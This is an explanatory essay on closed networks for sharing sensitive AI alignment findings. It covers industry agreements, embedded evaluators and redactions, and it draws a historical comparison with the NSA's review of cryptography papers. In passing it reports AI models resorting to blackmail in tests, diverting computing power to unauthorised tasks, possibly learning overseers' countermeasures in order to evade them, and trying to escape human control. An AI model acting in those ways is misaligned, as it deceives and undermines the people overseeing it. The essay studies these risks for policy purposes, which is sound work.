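# Can a closed network for sensitive AI alignment findings stay closed?

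## What is a closed network for alignment findings, and who wants one?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. An alignment finding is a result about how to do that, or about how systems fail to behave that way. Researchers publish many of these findings openly, in papers and blog posts. But some are dual-use, meaning they can protect people and can also help someone cause harm or build a more dangerous system.

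A closed network is one proposed way of handling sensitive alignment findings. Its members come from several organisations and share findings with each other but not with the public. The network vets, or checks, each person or organisation before granting access. In a tiered network, each finding also has a sensitivity level, called its tier, which determines which members may see it. Under ordinary company secrecy, by contrast, a firm keeps a result from everyone outside it, including its rivals' safety teams.

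A closed network has to keep its findings inside and its research productive. A finding can leak when a member shares or loses it or a thief takes it, and outsiders can also reach it through independent rediscovery. Staying productive is difficult because science depends on criticism from people who had no part in the work, and a closed network cuts off most of them. The two requirements conflict, since every new member brings more criticism but also one more chance of a leak.

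### Four kinds of sensitive finding

Some findings make models more capable as well as safer. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to produce the kind they preferred. Researchers intended it as an alignment technique, but it also turned language models into chatbots, which brought AI companies commercial success and led to more research on capability. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses RLHF as its example of work that can't be cleanly classified as safety or capability. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, could also advance both. *On optimism for interpretability*, a statement from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists richer control over the training process among the hoped-for benefits.

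Other findings expose weaknesses in safeguards, the filters and monitors that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A table of which systems fail against which types of attack helps developers fix the flaws, but it is just as useful to someone choosing a target. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests how well AI systems resist jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get round a model's safeguards. It gives each system an overall grade but reports results by hazard and by type of attack only for all systems combined. The stated reason is accuracy, since results this sensitive should be published only with margins of error, which version 1.0 cannot supply. Child-safety experts had advised that per-system results on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it, so withholding them also puts defenders at a disadvantage. Much safety work carries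 no such risk. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes alignment practices, which shape a model's behaviour, from safeguards such as monitoring set-ups. Descriptions of alignment practices rarely reveal a specific vulnerability, but details of safeguards can.

Another kind of sensitive finding is evidence that a model can do something dangerous, such as speed up a cyberattack. Even if the finding doesn't explain how, people can learn from it which model to investigate. AI companies now restrict access to some whole models because of such capabilities. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre about a TIME article, names GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos. For findings, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes developers privately briefing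 a government agency on a novel capability.

The remaining kind of finding may lose value if future models train on text describing it. One worry is that models could learn about tests and countermeasures. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* (2023) argues that the less a powerful system knows about its overseers' strategies, the less able it will be to evade them. The other worry is "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term that Alex Turner, now at Google DeepMind, coined for the possibility that models learn to misbehave from reading that AI misbehaves.

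Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study of Turner's hypothesis. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered that to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, roughly 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, although the rise disappeared on questions that had no matching synthetic documents. The same amount of text about well-behaved AI cut the rate to 9%.

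This is a weak argument for secrecy. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, far more than any network of researchers could hold back, and adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Turner himself doubted that self-censorship would matter among the trillions of other tokens in a training corpus. He later told Transformer, for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical".

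The worry about tests and countermeasures is better founded, because a single document can reveal something about them. Authors can publish such material with a canary string, a unique run of characters that lets developers filter the document out of training data, but this protection is incomplete. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was exposed to one of these strings in training, and Google filters out the text of particular benchmarks but not every document that carries a canary.

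### Proposals since 2018

The earliest proposal covered a single organisation. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its work would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

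Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, argued that nobody can tell in advance where a basic insight leads. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic computes guaranteed bounds on rounding error, and discovering it does nothing to make computers faster. Probability theory was central to how researchers invented image classifiers, even though a programmer can build one without thinking much about probability. A theory of alignment might resemble either one, and it could take years to find out which.

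He also gave a psychological reason. Researchers who expected to publish shied away from ideas whose consequences for capability they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. These are the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI offered no measure of what the closed sessions produced. MIRI expected substantial drawbacks: harder recruitment and fundraising, less feedback from outside scientists, and the overhead of keeping things private. On balance, it still predicted faster research. It also wanted to keep open the option of sharing particular findings with "other closed safety research groups", an arrangement close to a closed network.

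Four years later the alignment company Conjecture turned the idea into a set of rules. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, such as a technique for training networks faster. Every project gets one of three labels:

- Secret: only people on a written list may know about it, and the list can include outsiders.
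- Private: named groups may know, for instance Conjecture and one other alignment organisation.
- Public: anyone may know.

A coordinator has access to every secret and private project. Any new project that might conceivably advance capability should start as secret. A project can move from private to public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

The company keeps the lists short because the chance that everyone keeps the secrets falls quickly as membership grows, even if each person is very reliable. If each person keeps all the secrets with probability *p*, and people act independently, then all *n* people keep them with probability *p*ⁿ. For 30 people, the chance is 74% when *p* is 99%, 21% when *p* is 95% and 4% when *p* is 90%. These numbers are illustrative, and Conjecture did not measure anyone's reliability.

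Two parts of the policy matter for a network of several organisations. First, an employee who leaks intentionally is fired, but between organisations the penalty is mostly a ruined reputation. Conjecture thought this was enough because the field was small. Second, members should share sensitive material by word of mouth where possible, which leaves fewer documents that could get out but also fewer that a colleague could check.

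In September 2022, an independent researcher writing as porby called for a missing system to connect people across organisations. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022) imagines someone working alone who stumbles on a trick that improves a model's behaviour and also makes training dramatically faster. This person ought to tell somebody but has no way of knowing whom. porby proposed a central hub where it would be easy to submit work but hard to get access to it. Each item would carry a minimum access level, only a handful of people could read the most sensitive ones, and contracts would back up the technical controls.

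porby then put the idea to about a dozen people in the field. They thought it could be useful if it took off, but it solved no problem that any of them actually had. porby concluded that staff at large organisations would probably post nothing there that they would not publish anyway. The system also needed trusted, well-informed people to read submissions and connect researchers who could not see each other's work, and for that job there were "zero enthusiastic takers". A dozen conversations is a small sample. But the people with the right knowledge and standing were few, and they had research of their own to do.

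Soares gave the fullest endorsement of a network in 2023. He supported interpretability research but urged those doing it to stop publishing if they came to understand AI systems well enough to advance the capability frontier significantly. In that case, he favoured a network across organisations whose members would commit not to use their understanding to push capability forward and would share freely among themselves. He granted that narrower sharing does hinder research. His version has no tiers and relies on the commitment where Conjecture and porby rely on access levels, so a tiered network combines the two designs.

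More recent proposals have different motives. Albert (2025), in *Ethics Nexus*, sketches an international charitable hub through which organisations could share safety knowledge while guarding their own secrets, so it would mainly protect commercial information. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants wanted to share the broad lessons of risk models widely and reserve detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some of them wanted the level of detail to depend on a reader's security clearance or legal mandate. This is effectively tiering, though aimed at officials and technical bodies more than at a community of researchers.

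### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

None of these proposals gives a general way to decide which findings to close. The most careful attempt is Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), written after OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Critics of that decision borrowed the argument from computer security that publishing a flaw is the best way to get it fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe asked when that argument holds.

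On the attackers' side, they consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other, and whether attackers could understand and apply it. Publication therefore most helps actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but not capable enough to find it.

Both considerations apply to defenders as well. How much defenders benefit also depends on how many people will work on a fix once they know about the problem, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it is to distribute. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix, since a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Mechanical locks are harder. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Nuclear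 engineering findings help defenders even less, since a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI is more like physical locks than software, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded that publishing would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They also rejected the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result, and said researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good argument for common rules across organisations, but it gives little guidance to one laboratory acting alone.

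The framework has acknowledged limits. It leaves out the general benefits of open science, and its main analysis covers only deliberate misuse, whereas MIRI and Conjecture worried mostly about developers who build powerful systems carelessly. An appendix suggests extending the analysis to negligent users, and with that extension the framework sorts the four kinds of finding fairly well. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can repair a weak safeguard centrally, so the natural course is to tell the company first and the public later. If the model's weights are already on thousands of private computers, no central repair is possible, and the case for a longer silence is stronger. Evidence of a dangerous capability is worth publishing mainly when the people who must prepare for it do not yet know about it.

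Findings that boost capability are the worst fit, because there is no patch against a competitor who trains models faster. Developers a little behind the leaders are the most likely to gain from such a finding, since the leaders may well discover the technique themselves. Keeping the finding closed would therefore slow the followers more than the leaders, and proponents of closing it need to say whether they want that.

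### Does published alignment work speed up capability?

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to publish working attacks on released models. Even *On closed-door AI safety research*, which mostly argues for openness, accepts that companies should withhold these attacks. People disagree about findings that might make models more capable.

Opponents of closure say that published safety work helps safety much more than it helps capability. On the alignment forums, they argue that if ten people work on capability for every equally talented person working on safety, moving every safety researcher to capability work would speed it up by about a tenth at most. What safety researchers contribute to capability by accident must be smaller. If a ban on publishing halved the speed of safety research, the loss to safety would far outweigh the gain from withholding that accidental contribution. Opponents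 add that good capability ideas are hard to find, and that busy engineers ignore an idea until somebody shows it working in experiments.

Supporters of closure reply that the arithmetic deals in averages, and that a few findings may matter far more than the number of people behind them would suggest. Their usual example is RLHF, though people dispute how much it accelerated AI. Interpretability is another test case. In 2023 alignment researchers argued over H3, or "Hungry Hungry Hippos", a language-model design that appeared to owe something to interpretability work. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) knew of other papers whose authors credited interpretability for an advance, but knew of no real advance that had come from it, and in particular none that had lasted as models grew. The commenter drew only a modest conclusion from this, because so few capability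 ideas from any source survive that each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect.

That record favours the opponents, but it is only a forum commenter's recollection from 2023, and company laboratories had reasons not to disclose where their gains came from.

Opponents also argue that safety and capability are hard to tell apart. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* cites scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check unaided. It makes up a large share of the companies' safety research, and the commenter considers it quite useful for capability. If the two overlap this much, a rule that closes anything capability-relevant could close most of the field. It would also give companies an excuse to keep safety techniques to themselves for commercial advantage, which the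 post calls "safety hoarding". Other companies would then release models that those techniques could have made safer, and several teams would do the same work in parallel. The post's author suspects that some hoarding already happens but thinks that more mundane causes, such as lack of time to write papers, explain most unpublished work.

Supporters of closure see the blurring as a reason to restrict publication. If researchers cannot tell beforehand which insights are dangerous, open publication forces them to guess before they speak to anyone. MIRI valued its policy because it let researchers discuss an idea with colleagues first and judge the danger only before making it public. A closed network would let them do the same with colleagues elsewhere. This seems to me the best argument for having one, and it holds even if most alignment findings are not hazardous.

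In statements from 2025 and 2026, the concern about alignment findings partly shifted from speeding up AI capabilities to who controls the models. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also helps whoever gives the instructions. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, calls the overall effect an open empirical question, and asks that alignment papers routinely include a short assessment of dual-use risk. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) goes further, arguing that governments and companies already use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. Yet its remedies are competition between models, better auditing, public education and reflection by researchers, and most of those need more openness. *In Which Areas of Technical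 AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) still raises the older concern, listing an accidental advance of the global capability frontier among the risks of joint safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes making the evidence behind safety claims public while allowing some details to stay restricted.

Soares endorsed a network, but his position in 2023 was qualified. He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and thought the field needed to grow, which closure would hinder. He also expected that if the field succeeded enough to matter, it would find serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, and would have to go private by then. On that view, researchers should set up the network while it still has little to protect, but porby found that few people see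 a reason to join at that stage.

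## What closed channels for AI safety findings exist today?

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes the largest AI companies, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to warn each other privately about certain dangers of their most advanced models. Companies also keep some safety research to themselves, let outside evaluators work in their offices, and give government institutes early access to models. The Forum's agreement is the closest of these to a closed network because its members exchange findings with each other.

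### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limited sharing to member firms and to three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that a model learns from.
- Threats: attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who is behind an attempt and how they go about it.
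- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

The announcement did not name the signatories. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also lists Amazon and Meta as participants. Since every member signed, the longer list is probably correct.

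The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* gave a first account of the results in February 2026. It reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, from collections of jailbreaks to "enhanced safety protocols". It also reported that the Forum had used the agreement to prepare guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could come from a defender or an attacker. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It gave no example of a repaired flaw and no count of items exchanged, and all of this evidence comes from the Forum.

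The agreement also controls what a recipient may do with shared information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, strengthening safeguards and doing safety research, all restricted to safety and security. Soares wanted members of his network to make a similar promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. Such a promise is fairly easy to keep for a jailbreak, which has few uses besides attack and defence. It would be much harder to keep for a better training method, because engineers who understand one can't easily ignore it when they build the next model.

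In February the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also wanted secure channels to governments and a way to distribute tools too sensitive for public release. By May it was still working on admitting other companies. New members would bring more reports of attacks, but they would usually also be competitors, and the Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage or expose them to penalties.

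The text of the agreement is not public, so outsiders can't judge how binding it is or whether anyone enforces it. They also can't tell how many people inside each company see the shared material, whether access is tiered, or what happens to a member that leaks. Sharing is voluntary, so a company could comply while holding back its most useful findings. One commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* said some industry groups are powerful and independent, while others are an easy way to get good publicity. The commenter wanted to know the Forum's full-time staff count, budget and board members to judge where it falls in that range.

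It is also unclear whether the agreement covers alignment methods, since all three categories describe problems rather than solutions. The post welcomes the inclusion of model autonomy among the capabilities of concern, but notes that the public description doesn't appear to commit members to sharing ways of dealing with it, such as alignment techniques. The "enhanced safety protocols" in the later update may include such techniques. Safety research is a permitted use of shared findings, but that doesn't oblige anyone to share them. The agreement therefore clearly covers weaknesses in safeguards and evidence of dangerous capabilities, but a company that discovered a successor to RLHF could apparently keep it to itself and remain a member.

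### What companies keep to themselves

Each company decides alone how to handle everything outside the agreement. The most specific rule to become public is Google DeepMind's. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers now had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models. The newspaper's report does not show how many safety papers the embargo affects.

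Current and former OpenAI employees give conflicting accounts of how freely the company publishes its safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work goes unpublished and that the company should do more to release it. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk is published, though he added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who has left the company, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said that the number of approvals had grown and that it was much harder to publish work that described a problem without a solution. These accounts may be compatible, because French-Owen was writing mostly about practical safeguards and Gao about existential risk.

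At Anthropic, a prominent technical employee said in late 2023 that the policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, but that not all of it was published. More recently, another researcher described staff as "generally very free to publish things". Teams there weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. This evidence is all anecdotal, and the author collected it partly through personal contacts.

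The post suggests several commercial motives for safety hoarding:

- A company may want to be known as the only safe supplier, or to keep a technique that makes its models more useful.
- If it expects stricter laws, it may save a technique that would let it comply before its rivals.
- A technique may be too expensive to use, and publishing it would invite the question of why the company doesn't use it.
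- A paper on an unsolved problem can bring bad publicity.

The last motive has some support. A commenter recalled that after Anthropic published tests in which its Claude model resorted to blackmail, many news articles vilified Claude, so the company willing to report such results took the blame. Another commenter doubted that reputation gives companies much reason to hoard work on catastrophic risk, because that risk falls on everyone and a customer gains almost nothing by choosing the supplier that adds slightly less to it. The author replied that everyday and catastrophic failures overlap, since a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs a business money today and is also a warning sign of something worse.

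Findings can go unpublished for innocent reasons other than a lack of time to write papers. Staff under pressure to release products may apply a result internally long before they write it up. Much useful safety work is engineering that builds on published methods, and the people who do it may not think it novel enough for a paper. A team may also hold back a preliminary result until it is sure the result won't cause a false alarm.

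Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart, because hoarding and lack of time both leave a result unpublished. The best evidence of hoarding comes from another industry. In interviews for a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which the post summarises, people at self-driving car companies treated safety knowledge as a private competitive asset and were reluctant to share crash data. The post argues that AI companies have had less reason to behave this way so far, because they can sell a model without first showing that it is safe. That would change if regulation tightened.

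Whether a company would share a withheld paper through a closed network depends on why it withheld it. If the company fears headlines, it could share the paper there, since only other safety teams would see it, not journalists. The post's author expects company lawyers and publicists to approve that kind of sharing more readily than publication. But if the company wants an advantage over its rivals, it would rather share nothing, because the network would be made up of those rivals.

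### Outside evaluators with inside access

A company can also get criticism without publishing by giving outside critics access to internal information. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also do evaluations for Anthropic.

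Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They may publish what they find, and Anthropic can't veto it. However, Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That discretion weakens METR's freedom to publish, because Anthropic has an interest in secrecy and also interprets the limits on it.

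OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the description of each one's task in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire is studying what goes on inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

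Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

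Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce may also test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. This deprives the public of information about unreleased models that it has few other ways to get. An independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some power to act on the findings, will receive them in full, without redactions.

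As written, Anthropic's terms are more generous than OpenAI's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Conversations with employees help evaluators discover what they have failed to ask. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

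METR now works inside both companies, but its job is to assess each one, not to carry findings between them. Embedded evaluation therefore gives a company outside critics without giving its rivals anything. It also creates new places where material could leak. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its paid account for public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. A company's own restricted systems can fail too, as the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed.

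### What the redactions remove

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how much the public loses. In May it published a review of Anthropic's case that no model up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed more than a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Outside readers can easily catch small errors like this, which the people who ran the survey may overlook.

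METR knew much more about Anthropic than the published text contained. For an earlier review, it read five passages missing from the public version of the report it was reviewing, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Withholding information need not distort the result. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions except where noted.

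There can be a good reason to withhold evidence, for instance if it details what a company's monitoring would miss. But safety teams at other companies could use those details to check their own monitoring. A closed network could share the details with those teams, which embedded evaluation doesn't do.

Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence is harder to see in METR's study of how much faster the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, where they held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.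 METR concluded in November that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The public wording made the estimate sound more settled than it was, and the fuller wording probably would not have helped an attacker.

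The redaction rules for this assessment were also looser than the predefined categories Anthropic announced in October. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company could redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Such a notice lets readers judge how far to trust a conclusion without revealing anything sensitive, and a closed network could adopt the same rule for papers that rest on restricted findings.

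A notice still can't replace the evidence. In September the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra warned that people were discussing audits of AI companies before the science was ready to support them. There are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or refute. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Outsiders know which rules an accountant applied when certifying a company's books, but an AI evaluator has to choose the method as well as apply it, and critics can't correct a poor choice if they never see what it was based on.

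### Government institutes

Governments have their own channels, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. AISI has typically tested major models before their release. Companies take part voluntarily, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes OpenAI as among the first to do so.

National interest reportedly limited the British institute's access to new models in September 2026. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the White House had asked both companies not to give the models to the institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays the report and adds that neither company had confirmed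 it before publication. The institute had already missed out on another new model that month. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies".

The request was only for a delay, but a delay past the release date removes most of the value of testing before release, and the British institute can't share findings about a model it hasn't seen. The episode also exposes a weakness in any international network whose members depend on companies in one country for access. Even if those companies are willing to share and the other members pass every check, that country's government can still put its own review first.

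The table compares the channels. Most of the failures in the last column are cases where too little information got through, though leaks from a closed channel may go unnoticed or unreported.

| Channel | Members | Contents | Publication rules | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Members only; the Forum publishes general updates | None in the Forum's updates; outsiders can't check |
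| Company publication review | Each company's own staff | Unpublished safety research | The company decides; Google DeepMind reportedly embargoes "strategic" papers for six months | Some OpenAI staff met pushback on papers about severe risks |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR; SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate | For METR, internal tools, data and private versions of risk reports | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but decides what fits the redaction categories | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative; two security near-misses at METR |
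| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce | Selected models, training records and internal tests | Assessors publish; OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce can't report on internal-only models | Narrower access than Altman promised |
| Government institutes | CAISI, AISI and the companies that volunteer | Models for testing, often before release | Depend on voluntary agreements with companies | The White House reportedly asked companies to hold new models back from AISI |

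## What did the NSA's review of cryptography papers achieve?

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers foreign communications for the US government and protects the government's own. In 1981 it agreed with American academics on a voluntary pre-publication review of papers on cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. Authors could ignore the agency's advice. The review calmed an angry dispute and gave the NSA an early look at new research. But it kept very few results out of print, and the discoveries that had worried the agency most were already public when the review began.

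### Threats, secrecy orders and grants

Until the 1970s governments did nearly all serious work on codes, and did it in secret. Then businesses began sending valuable data between computers and needed to protect it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had discovered it earlier but not published it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced a practical version called RSA. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a very large number.

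The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had seen no classified material, but it regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) lists the NSA's fears about open publication. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA couldn't break, or notice that their existing ones were weak. Published theory might also help someone break American codes, which stayed in use for decades. Some encoding equipment in service in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War.

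The open conflict began in July 1977, when Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium with several cryptography papers. He warned that publishing such work might break the law on arms exports. "These modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect," he wrote. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency disowned the letter, and a Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

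The letter disrupted research for a few months even though nobody enforced it. On their lawyers' advice, the MIT researchers stopped mailing out the RSA paper, for which they had received 7,000 requests. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but recommended that students not present their own work, because the university might find it hard to justify paying their legal bills. Hellman therefore spoke for two of them, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, while they stood on the stage. MIT later resumed its mailings. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to stay away from, hoping to avoid a clash, but its staff wouldn't tell him.

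Secrecy orders on patents had more force. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The notice contained no reasons, no end date and no route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

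These orders were part of a much larger system. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) explains that the Patent Office had to impose an order whenever a defence agency requested one. The legal test was whether an agency head thought disclosure would harm national security, and agencies had delegated that judgment to much more junior officials. Between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force at any time in the two decades after 1958, and no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. Military contractors expected secrecy, so the system caused little controversy until agencies used it on academics and small inventors, who could go to the newspapers.

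The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF) sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but refused to accept objections without reasons. In July and August 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He wrote that publishing the probable results would seriously damage national security, and suggested that both men seek NSA funding instead. Adleman feared that the agency would then classify his work. The NSF eventually funded both. Adleman's award required him to report anything that might need classification and to withhold it during a review of up to 60 days.

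Judging research at the proposal stage had already failed once. The NSA had approved an earlier NSF grant to Rivest, and he used the money to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The NSA employed some of the world's best cryptographers, and their failure to foresee an application so important to their own field supports Soares's argument that nobody can tell in advance where a basic insight will lead.

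### How the voluntary scheme worked

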